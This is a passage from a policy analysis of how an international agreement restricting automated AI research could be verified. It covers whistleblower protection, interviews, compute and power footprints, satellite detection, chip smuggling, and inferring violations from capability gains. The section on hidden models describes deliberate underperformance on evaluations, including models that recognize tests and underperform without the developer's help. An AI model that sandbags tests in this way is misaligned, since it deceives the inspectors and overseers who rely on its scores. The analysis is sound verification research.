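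States have often punished people who exposed treaty violations. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. Under Rotblat's proposal, the law would have protected him. A cheating government could ignore such a law, but it would find it harder to present the whistleblower as a traitor, and other countries would notice if it repealed the law.

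Clear orders from leaders can also encourage people to report. In Scher's example, James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages. But Schlesinger wanted to know what his agency had done. If a leader running a secret project gave the same order, it would be only for show, and employees would probably understand that.

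### What the law protects now

Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. When Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for "a right to warn" in June 2024, the risks that worried them weren't illegal. A ban on restricted research would partly solve this problem by making the research itself illegal. Employees would still need protection for reporting it to somebody outside their country.

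| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who can receive a protected report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in some urgent cases |
| California | A law known as SB 53 has protected certain employees of leading AI developers since January 2026 | The employer, the state attorney general and federal authorities |
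| US Congress | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill | The employer and federal authorities, if it passes |

None of these protects people who report to a foreign government or an international verification body. The EU comes closest, since an engineer in France can report to the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, which has an anonymous channel. But the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. A secret state project could easily fall under both exceptions.

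SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many people who might know about a hidden experiment. IFP thinks SB 53 could apply to automated AI research if an employee reasonably believes the work creates a catastrophic danger or violates the law.

The bill in Congress would cover current and former employees and contractors, and it offers no rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September, and that it was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

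Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a sponsor's office said the bill would replace the state's frontier safety law with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned revision that would leave stricter state laws in place and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models.

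An employee who reported a violation to a rival power could be prosecuted. American trade secret law protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign or international ones. In China, giving state secrets to an organization outside the country can lead to life in prison. The parties to a treaty would have to change such laws before employees could safely report through an international channel.

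### Interviews and signed statements

People who would not report a violation may still reveal one by accident in an interview. Inspectors could question members of a project separately about who approved a job, when it started and how many chips it used, then compare the answers with each other and with the logs. People who have agreed on a false story may not have agreed on every detail. A small, well-prepared group could still keep its answers consistent, and honest people also misremember details.

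Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a researcher is unlikely to accuse her government while one of its officials is listening. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, and inspectors took nobody abroad. Regular private meetings with all relevant employees would at least make any one interview less conspicuous.

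Scher's catalogue also includes signed statements. Every few months, five or more employees from different divisions would declare that their organization was neither doing nor planning restricted research. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. The method is cheap and might make a manager at an ordinary company ask more questions before signing, but Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A state could keep the signers unaware of the restricted research, so they would believe what they signed. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the signers and asking each about her own area, such as what a particular group of chips had been used for.

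### Lie detection

Inspectors can't reliably tell whether people are lying by watching them. A 2006 review of more than 200 studies found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Polygraphs, which measure bodily signs of stress, may do better, but they aren't reliable enough for screening. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

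When violators are rare, a polygraph can flag far more innocent people than violators. The US National Research Council's 2003 report on polygraphs, which Scher cites, gives an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test more accurate than real polygraphs had been shown to be. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. Inspectors could check the records of a few people who failed, but a failed test wouldn't be evidence of a violation.

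Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. A reliable lie detector would help inspectors, but a cheating state could also use it on every employee to find out who had talked to them.

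## How small a hidden research project could be, and how it might be found

The fewer people a hidden project needs, the more its discovery depends on detecting its equipment. An automated project needs chips to run both the AI systems that do the research and the experiments they design. Someone has to obtain those chips, put them in a building and supply them with electricity.

### Chips for the AI researchers

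Few companies say how many users one chip can serve, but DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its inference service in February 2025. On average, the service used about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections. These chips produced 168 billion tokens of output, or about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a chip served about 50 users at once.

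Agents need more memory than chat users do. DeepSeek's chips held about 5,000 tokens in memory for a typical answer, but an agent working on a large program may need 50,000. If memory is the limit, a chip can run only about 5 such agents at once, and a much larger model might reduce that to one. But agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, and the chip can serve other agents in the meantime.

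Inference has become more efficient since then. In September 2025 the developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, reported about 13,400 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek's model on Nvidia's newer GB200 system. DeepSeek's own chips had produced about 1,850. Both figures count only the chips that generate output. A GB200 chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the gain was about threefold per H100-equivalent. The test used short prompts, however, and the gain might be smaller for agents with long ones.

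Anthropic's roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents would need 600 H100-equivalents at 50 agents per chip, 6,000 at 5 per chip, and 30,000 at 1 per chip. Five per chip seems reasonable for a model about the size of DeepSeek's. A hidden project could also manage with far fewer agents. At 5 per chip, 1,000 agents would need 200 chips.

The agents' chips can be in different buildings, because each group of agents can use its own copy of the model. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes, so a copy fits on one server with eight H200s. But DeepSeek achieved its high output by spreading the model over groups of 32 and 144 chips, so a project scattered across single servers would run fewer agents per chip.

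### Chips for their experiments

The other part of the footprint varies much more. The table uses the earlier assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip.

| Chips for experiments | FLOP in 100 days | What they could support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 28 small experiments of 10^21 FLOP each |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | One training run the size of GPT-3's |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Tests of new methods at nearly the scale of DeepSeek-R1 |
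| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Eight or nine runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Three very large runs of 10^26 FLOP each |

Eight chips were enough hardware for about half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued, but if 30,000 agents shared them, each would get only 23 seconds of one chip's time a day. How much the agents could still achieve depends on how well labor can replace computing, which remains unsettled.

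A more balanced small project might have 1,000 agents and 1,000 chips for experiments, and would need about 1,200 chips in total. It could develop new training methods and test whether they still worked at a fairly large scale. A large project, with 30,000 agents and 10,000 chips for experiments, would need about 16,000 chips in total and could also train capable models of its own.

A small hidden project could be dangerous even though it couldn't train a leading model, because a state could use it to collect better methods for years, then leave the agreement and apply them in its declared data centers.

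### How much electricity the chips need

The conversion from chips to power follows Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers. A GB200 chip can draw 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses. The result is 2.5 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, or 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Actual H100s are less efficient and need nearly 2 kilowatts each, so a project that relied on old or smuggled chips would use more electricity.

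| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.2 kilowatts each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | Less than a fast charger for one electric car |
| 1,200 (the small project) | 1.4 megawatts | A large office building or hospital |
| 16,000 (the large project) | 19 megawatts | A sizeable factory |
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | A large electric steel furnace |

Known AI data centers are much larger than the small project would be. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs 147 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. At that rate, the small project would use about as much electricity as 1,400 homes.

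### Satellites and heat

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse when seen from above. Analysts then count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much electricity the building uses, since it has to get rid of about the same amount of energy as heat.

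At a Google site in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI's analysts found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook the cooling units for a different type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

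Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. The database concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most that opened before 2024, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it could miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, and that standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI also relies heavily on permits and company statements, which a secret project would avoid or falsify.

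The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 40,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack distinctive features. Even for large sites, the report finds that satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding data centers whose locations aren't already known. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometer, so covering China once would cost about $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, but their analysts would still have to decide which of millions of buildings to examine closely.

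Thermal images can show that a building gives off heat even when its cooling equipment is out of sight. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a known site is operating. Such images are less useful for finding a small site, because bakeries, laundries and cold stores also produce heat around the clock. A project could also release its heat into a river or a city's heating system. Satellites would therefore probably detect a new site with 100,000 chips, might miss the large project if it took over an old factory, and would almost certainly miss the small one.

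### Electricity records

Inspectors with access to power companies' billing records could look for buildings that use far more electricity than their stated business needs, or that use as much at night as during the day. This might expose a private group running 1,000 chips in a warehouse, but not one running eight. A government hiding its own project could order the power company to change the records.

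Comparing the electricity a country generates with its total declared use wouldn't help find a hidden project of 120 megawatts. China uses more than 1,100 gigawatts on average, so such a project would use about 0.01% of that, far less than is lost in power lines.

A hidden project could avoid the power company by generating its own electricity. The small project would need only one or two large diesel generators and regular fuel deliveries. A bigger plant is hard to conceal. In early 2025, photographers in a chartered airplane captured images of 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, although its permits allowed only 15, but the photographers already knew where to look.

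A state would do better to put the chips somewhere that already uses a lot of electricity. An aluminum smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so diverting 19 of them to a computer hall would hardly change its electricity bills.

### Chip production, sales and smuggling

Chips are easier to track from the few factories that make them than to find afterward. Inspectors could add up the chips those factories have made, subtract the ones they have counted in declared data centers or seen destroyed, and investigate the difference. Unlike satellite imagery, this method works whatever kind of building the chips are in, but it works much better for future chips than for those already sold.

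"AI 2040: Plan A," summarized by Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes how governments might trace existing chips. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first. Within a year, governments would account for every owner with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing (in the scenario, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth $18 million). They would fail to trace about 1% of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners had discarded old chips. Satellite images would later reveal about half of the missing chips. To find the rest, the governments would offer cash and legal amnesty to people who came forward.

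If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the world's stock, the total is 280 million, and the last untraced 0.5% is 1.4 million chips, nearly 90 times what the large project needs. The small project, with 1,200 chips, would be below the scenario's threshold even if its owner bought them openly. The 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would formally cover a project of that size, but inspectors would then have to trace individual servers.

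Current records also miss many smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, collected reports of illegal sales to China. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, which at the same price per chip would contain about 7,800 chips. A Chinese startup founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Sellers used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys.

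A single order of 2,400 chips is twice what the small project would need. Investigators and journalists uncovered these deals, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many they missed. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, notes that American rules require exporters to trace their customers down the supply chain, but that enforcement has gaps, especially where intermediaries are involved.

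A treaty would make private smuggling harder, because the smugglers' own government would have promised to help catch them. A state could still build a secret stock by diverting chips before the treaty took effect, when doing so broke no agreement. But it would then have trouble replacing the chips as they failed. If, for illustration, 5% of the hidden chips failed each year, about 60% would remain after ten years.

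### Intelligence

Intercepted messages, hacked computers and human sources could reveal a project too small for any satellite to detect, for example through an order for cooling pumps or a minister's telephone call. American and British intelligence followed the network that supplied Libya with centrifuge parts, and in October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying some of them, the *BBC China*. Libya renounced its nuclear program two months later.

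Intelligence agencies can also work out what a building is for. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had known about the site for several years but had waited to disclose it until they were confident of its purpose.

An AI project would give eavesdroppers less to intercept than either of these programs. It needs few suppliers once it has its chips, and its agents can work on computers with no outside connection. Most of the messages worth intercepting come from buying equipment, recruiting people and reporting to superiors. A very small project may produce hardly any, though one careless message would still be enough to expose it. Agencies are also reluctant to reveal how they learned something, so they may know about a project for years before they can use that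 knowledge in an official complaint. They could instead point inspectors to a building that satellites had already photographed.

### Plan A's estimate for a state project

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed analysis of how large a hidden state project might be. The analysis assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States makes a competent effort to stop it. The group is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later detection. In one branch of the group's scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

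At 1.2 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 600 megawatts, twice the capacity of Colossus. By 2029, when the scenario's agreement begins, more efficient chips would reduce the power needed. Satellites would probably still detect the project if it were in one place, so it might be spread over dozens of sites, but then more people would know about it.

Even so, the group expects such a project to progress slowly compared with lawful ones. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, about half of which do AI research. The hidden project would have one chip for every 200 in lawful research. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses a figure of 1.5% for hidden computing, slightly above the top of the group's range. It reports the group's calculation that a project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an AI system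 that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan also reports that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones.

A project that has to stay hidden for a decade runs a considerable risk of discovery. If the risk were 10% a year and independent from year to year, the chance of discovery over ten years would be 65%. At 20% a year, it would be 89%. The AI Futures Project thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of the size in its scenario even without new technology. It is more confident that no such project would remain by 2040, because the scenario assumes better lie detectors and verification technology by then.

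The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and say they remain very uncertain. They also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster progress than the scenario shows, which could shorten the decade a hidden project needs.

The estimate also depends on Plan A's rules, which let lawful AI research continue. A hidden project can copy the published methods but has too few chips to keep up. Under a complete halt, nobody would be ahead of it, so a secret project with 100,000 chips that might matter little under Plan A could matter a great deal. The estimate is therefore only partly reassuring about the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

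Growth in lawful computing would also let owners keep more chips undeclared if the reporting threshold were a share of the world total. The scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. If governments still ignored owners with less than 0.001% of the total, each could have up to 600,000 without declaring them. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but more efficient chips would still fit the same computing power into less space, making it easier to hide. Alexander expects verification would become impossible if ordinary university hardware could train a dangerous AI system.

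### If a new method needs little computing

Some critics of this calculation expect the most dangerous advance to be an entirely new way of learning, developed by a few researchers on small models. They think it would make today's comparisons of chips irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, made this argument in 2025. He thinks that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups will probably be able to train superintelligence from scratch.

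The human brain makes this idea plausible. A common but very rough estimate is that matching its computation would take about 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the peak speed of one H100. If that estimate is right, and someone found a method as efficient as the brain's, a hidden project with 1,000 H100s could run about 1,000 systems with human-level learning. It could also copy what any one system learned to the others.

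The AI Futures Project answers that sudden improvements of this kind, which work with far less computing than the leading models use, have been rare. Gundlach's finding that most past gains depended on scale supports this. But automated researchers may try many more ideas than people have, so the past rarity of such improvements offers little protection.

The two sides also favor different policies. Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, so that companies gain less from searching for new methods and outsiders can spot dangerous ones. It would also favor progress through larger training runs, because governments can switch off a data center but can't recall a published algorithm. Critics want to stop researchers from publishing or sharing such methods. This would keep the methods from small groups, but if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments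 would still learn about them. Either could then use them in a secret project too small for the other to find.

Neither policy solves the detection problem. If the critics are right about the new method, its use could not be detected through satellites, electricity bills or chip records, and only intelligence or an insider would have much chance of exposing it.

### Stolen and openly released weights

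Someone who steals a model's weights today gets a useful tool, but still needs experts to build a better model. Once a model can do AI research without experts, a thief can use it as the research staff, running as many copies as the available chips allow without having to recruit or screen anyone.

Stealing a model also lets a hidden project skip training its first capable model, which is the stage that is easiest to detect. The project then needs only enough chips to run the stolen model, rather than 29,000 chips for 100 days. Under the draft agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents, a group could run a model the size of DeepSeek's on eight H200s and have eight chips left for experiments. At 5 agents per chip, it could run 40 agents, though probably fewer on a single server. The whole project would use about 30 kilowatts if it relied on these older chips. Today's models may not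 be good enough for such a project to achieve much, but a later stolen model might be.

Open release has the same effect without a theft. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments cannot recover every copy. They would therefore have to restrict the release of models able to do research before such models existed, possibly years before they agreed on anything else. Scher's catalogue includes measures of this kind. These restrictions would take useful tools away from universities and small companies. Regulators would also find it even harder to judge what a model could do than under a capability ceiling, because anyone can train open weights further.

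Security at declared data centers can reduce the theft of model weights. Alexander describes Plan A's data centers as having outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. For a 700-gigabyte model to take 20 years to copy, the whole site could send only about 1 kilobyte a second. Under the limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack discussed earlier, which was meant to hinder training, the same file could be sent from one rack in 81 days. A site that serves many customers therefore can't rely on slow connections alone, and has to check what it sends. Guards would also have to search everyone who left, because a drive that holds the whole model fits in a pocket.

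## Capability gains and new methods as indirect evidence of violation

The results of a secret project may reveal it even if satellite images and chip records don't. If an agreement limits both computing and research, AI models should improve slowly or not at all. A model that improves faster than the permitted chips, data and methods can explain suggests a violation, even if nobody knows where it occurred. Scher includes tests for such gains in his catalogue and thinks they are useful where inspectors can see little of the development itself, but he ranks them only eleventh among his twelve mechanisms for declared organizations.

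To infer a violation from capability gains, inspectors need a forecast of how capable models should be if everyone complies and a way to measure how capable they are. They also need access to unreleased models and an estimate of how wrong the measurement could be.

The best available measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* had given 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Individual scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the September data, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of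 about 2 points.

### How long a doubled pace would take to stand out

Suppose an agreement lets models keep improving at 14 points a year, and a developer secretly doubles the pace to 28. Its models then pull ahead of the forecast by about 1.2 points a month. As with compute accounting, inspectors who accept false alarms in 5% of tests and want a 95% chance of detection need a gap of 3.3 standard errors. If the standard error is 2 points, the gap must reach 6.6 points, which takes nearly six months.

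Inspectors also have to wait until they can test the model. One of the Anthropic models that METR examined had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express, and was still unreleased in early November. The last column of the table therefore adds three months.

| Actual pace, relative to the permitted one | Extra points a year | Months until the gap reaches 6.6 points | Months including the delay |
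|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3.5 | 23 | 26 |
| 1.5 times | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 times | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 times | 28 | 3 | 6 |

If a developer doubled its rate of progress, it would make about eighteen months of permitted progress in the nine months before inspectors noticed. Under a complete halt, the forecast would be flat, and inspectors would also take nine months to notice a developer that kept improving at 14 points a year.

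These figures are optimistic because they treat the forecast as exact. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.0 on 12 November 2026, but its 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 164.5 to 174.1. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, puts the frontier at 174. If the pace had doubled in early June, the frontier would have reached about 174 by mid-November, but that score is also just inside the interval for the old trend. The two sites may also be using different editions of the index, since GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia and 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Inspectors would have to rule out such a discrepancy before accusing anyone.

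### Why the forecast is weak

A treaty would need a forecast of what developers could lawfully achieve under untried restrictions, which is even harder than extending a past trend. Scher notes that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect what a model can do.

Published estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^23 FLOP one year after an agreement begins. The model should be about as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP at the start under the low estimate, or 6 × 10^24 under the high one. If the low estimate is correct, the developer could secretly use 20 times the computation it declared and the result would still be consistent with the high estimate. Restrictions on research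 should slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows by how much.

Models can also score higher with better instructions, better tools or more attempts at each problem, none of which necessarily breaks a rule. Inspectors could hold these conditions constant, much as the WeirdML test does by giving models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found no acceleration in capabilities on that test, but strong evidence of it on the three other measures it examined. Inspectors who relied on restricted tests might miss a model that becomes dangerous with good tools, so they would need to test each model with and without the restrictions.

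A new method can also double the pace. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

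If a treaty had limited only the size of training runs, inspectors in 2024 would have seen the pace of capability gains double for a lawful reason, the development of reasoning models. If the treaty had instead banned research into better training methods, developing those models would probably have violated it. Benchmark scores would then have been a good warning, but they couldn't have shown who did the research or where.

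### What the 2026 data showed

METR's November assessment of Anthropic was close to a trial run of this kind of inference, with far more cooperation than a treaty inspector could expect. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analyzed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A government defending its own developer would choose the analysis that gave 1.1.

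The cause of the speed-up was even harder to identify. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Claude was doing a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research, which is consistent with METR's explanation but doesn't prove it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

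In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions. Even if people do their own tasks much faster, the whole company may not speed up by the same factor.

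The public scores gave much less warning. In September, Epoch AI still fitted a straight line to the best scores since late 2024. thezvi argues that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the treaty had relied on that forecast, inspectors would have seen an anomaly, most likely because the forecast was wrong.

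METR's measurement could be wrong in either direction. The index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it was. But the measured pace could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

### Hidden models, deliberate underperformance and copying

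Inspectors can't test a model without access to it. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to see evaluations of companies' internal models, and a treaty could require developers to submit each model as soon as its training ends. Inspectors could then compare the submitted models with training records and ask about any large run that apparently produced no model. This would remove most of the three-month delay at declared sites. ETV Bharat reports that METR relied partly on scores Anthropic supplied for unreleased models, but a rival state would want to run the tests itself. These measures wouldn't cover a model trained at a secret site, and Scher accepts that the method doesn't work when development is entirely secret.

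Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. Developers currently want high scores because they attract customers, but under a treaty a high score could prompt an inspection. In the example, a developer could hide nearly six months of doubled progress by training its model to make mistakes on certain tasks, lowering its score by 6.6 points. The model might also do this without the developer's help, since models are getting better at recognizing tests. Scher says that evaluators don't yet have methods that reliably cope with this.

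The AI Futures Project recommends extra training on research tasks, which could expose a model that is withholding an ability. A little training should bring back an ability the model already has, whereas learning it from scratch would take much longer, so a sudden jump in the score would be suspicious. But the jump wouldn't prove intent to deceive, because an honest developer may have tuned its model for other work and left some of its abilities unused.

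The group also proposes private tests, which are harder to prepare for, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Searching the developer's research for training aimed at lowering scores is more promising at a company that has opened its records. The group gives no measured detection rates for any of these methods. Inspectors could also compare test results with the model's work for paying customers, who would soon complain if it performed as badly for them. They couldn't do this with a model that only the developer uses.

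A real capability gain is hard to interpret because it may come from copying another developer's method. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, a score of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason, an approach OpenAI had introduced commercially in September 2024. Even at a doubled pace of progress, a gain of that size would take nearly six months.

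A developer that is behind can make a jump in capability by adopting a rival's method, distilling the rival's model or stealing its weights. The AI Futures Project worries about Chinese companies distilling American models and stealing American algorithms. Any of these might well break other rules, but it wouldn't mean that the developer had done restricted research of its own.

Lineage tests and watermarks can expose some copying, within the limits described earlier. Inspectors can also consider whether a developer is behind or ahead of its rivals, because copying explains catching up much better than it explains setting a new record. They could therefore treat new records as more suspicious than catch-up gains. But a developer behind the frontier would then have some freedom to do restricted research and attribute the results to copying.

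### Looking for unfamiliar training methods

Scher's catalogue contains another indirect test, which he considers especially valuable. Inspectors could review the training code on the largest clusters, which are probably declared and monitored, and may notice a method that no permitted research explains. This could expose a project with a small secret cluster because such a project usually needs far more chips to get the full benefit of a better training method.

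Inspectors would start with a library of methods publicly known when the agreement began, and add new ones as the verification body approved them. Developers would submit the code for every training run above a certain size. An AI system could compare the code with the library and flag anything unfamiliar that might improve general-purpose models. The developer would then have to show where the flagged method came from, for example by pointing to a publication or a registered project. Inspectors would also need to re-run parts of the training to make sure the submitted code was the code that ran.

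A major advantage of this test is that it doesn't require a forecast of progress. It also limits a hidden project's ability to train large models with its new methods. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight years. A declared site with 100,000 could do it in a month, but it would have to show inspectors the new method.

The benefit is smaller under the strict draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP anyway. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about a month without help from a declared site. A state could also save its new methods until it left the agreement, when no one would be reviewing its code. Scher acknowledges that the review can't stop a project from developing methods in a secret data center and using them there.

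A developer could also discover a method in secret and then stage its discovery in a registered project. For example, a secret project might find a better rule for adjusting a model's weights, and some months later the developer could have a registered speech recognition project test the same rule. Inspectors could look for the failures that normally come before a success. If one idea in ten usually works, the chance that a project's first five ideas all work is 1 in 100,000. However, a careful developer would include some failed experiments to make the discovery look real.

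Reviewers will also find many harmless changes, because engineers constantly adjust training code. The most direct test of whether a change matters is to train two small models, one with the change and one without. But the agreement restricts this kind of experiment, and the reviewers would learn the result, so they would have to run it on a guarded cluster and limit who saw the findings.

### Who decides what an anomaly means

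A surprising score or an unfamiliar method is a good reason to ask for training records, repeat a test or inspect a site, but it isn't enough to establish a violation. Scher writes that measured performance can "only indicate a need for further investigation". The review of methods deserves much the same caution, because developers can discover the same idea independently.

Someone then has to decide what the investigation has shown, which even cooperative parties found difficult in 2026. METR, for example, had doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold. In November, thezvi reports, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" too. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. Anthropic can make this judgment itself under a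 voluntary policy, but a treaty would need someone else to make it.

In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this isn't a procedure. Plan A would place each country's computing where the other could destroy it, but has no rules for settling a disagreement before one of them does so. Governments would want to know those rules before signing.

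Plan A's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better design. They argued that openness about research, combined with mutual vulnerability, would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign, since a state could threaten destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as economic advantage. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch, while a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. The creators' reply is a reasonable argument that Plan A is better than no agreement, but the critic is right that ambiguous evidence makes the missing rules more important. It is also hard to design a tie-breaking vote that both Washington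 and Beijing would accept.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly that monitoring can help show whether a state broke a rule, but can't give the state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He notes that Plan A's creators individually put the chance that it happens at 3% to 15%, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He would start with narrower obligations, outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal.

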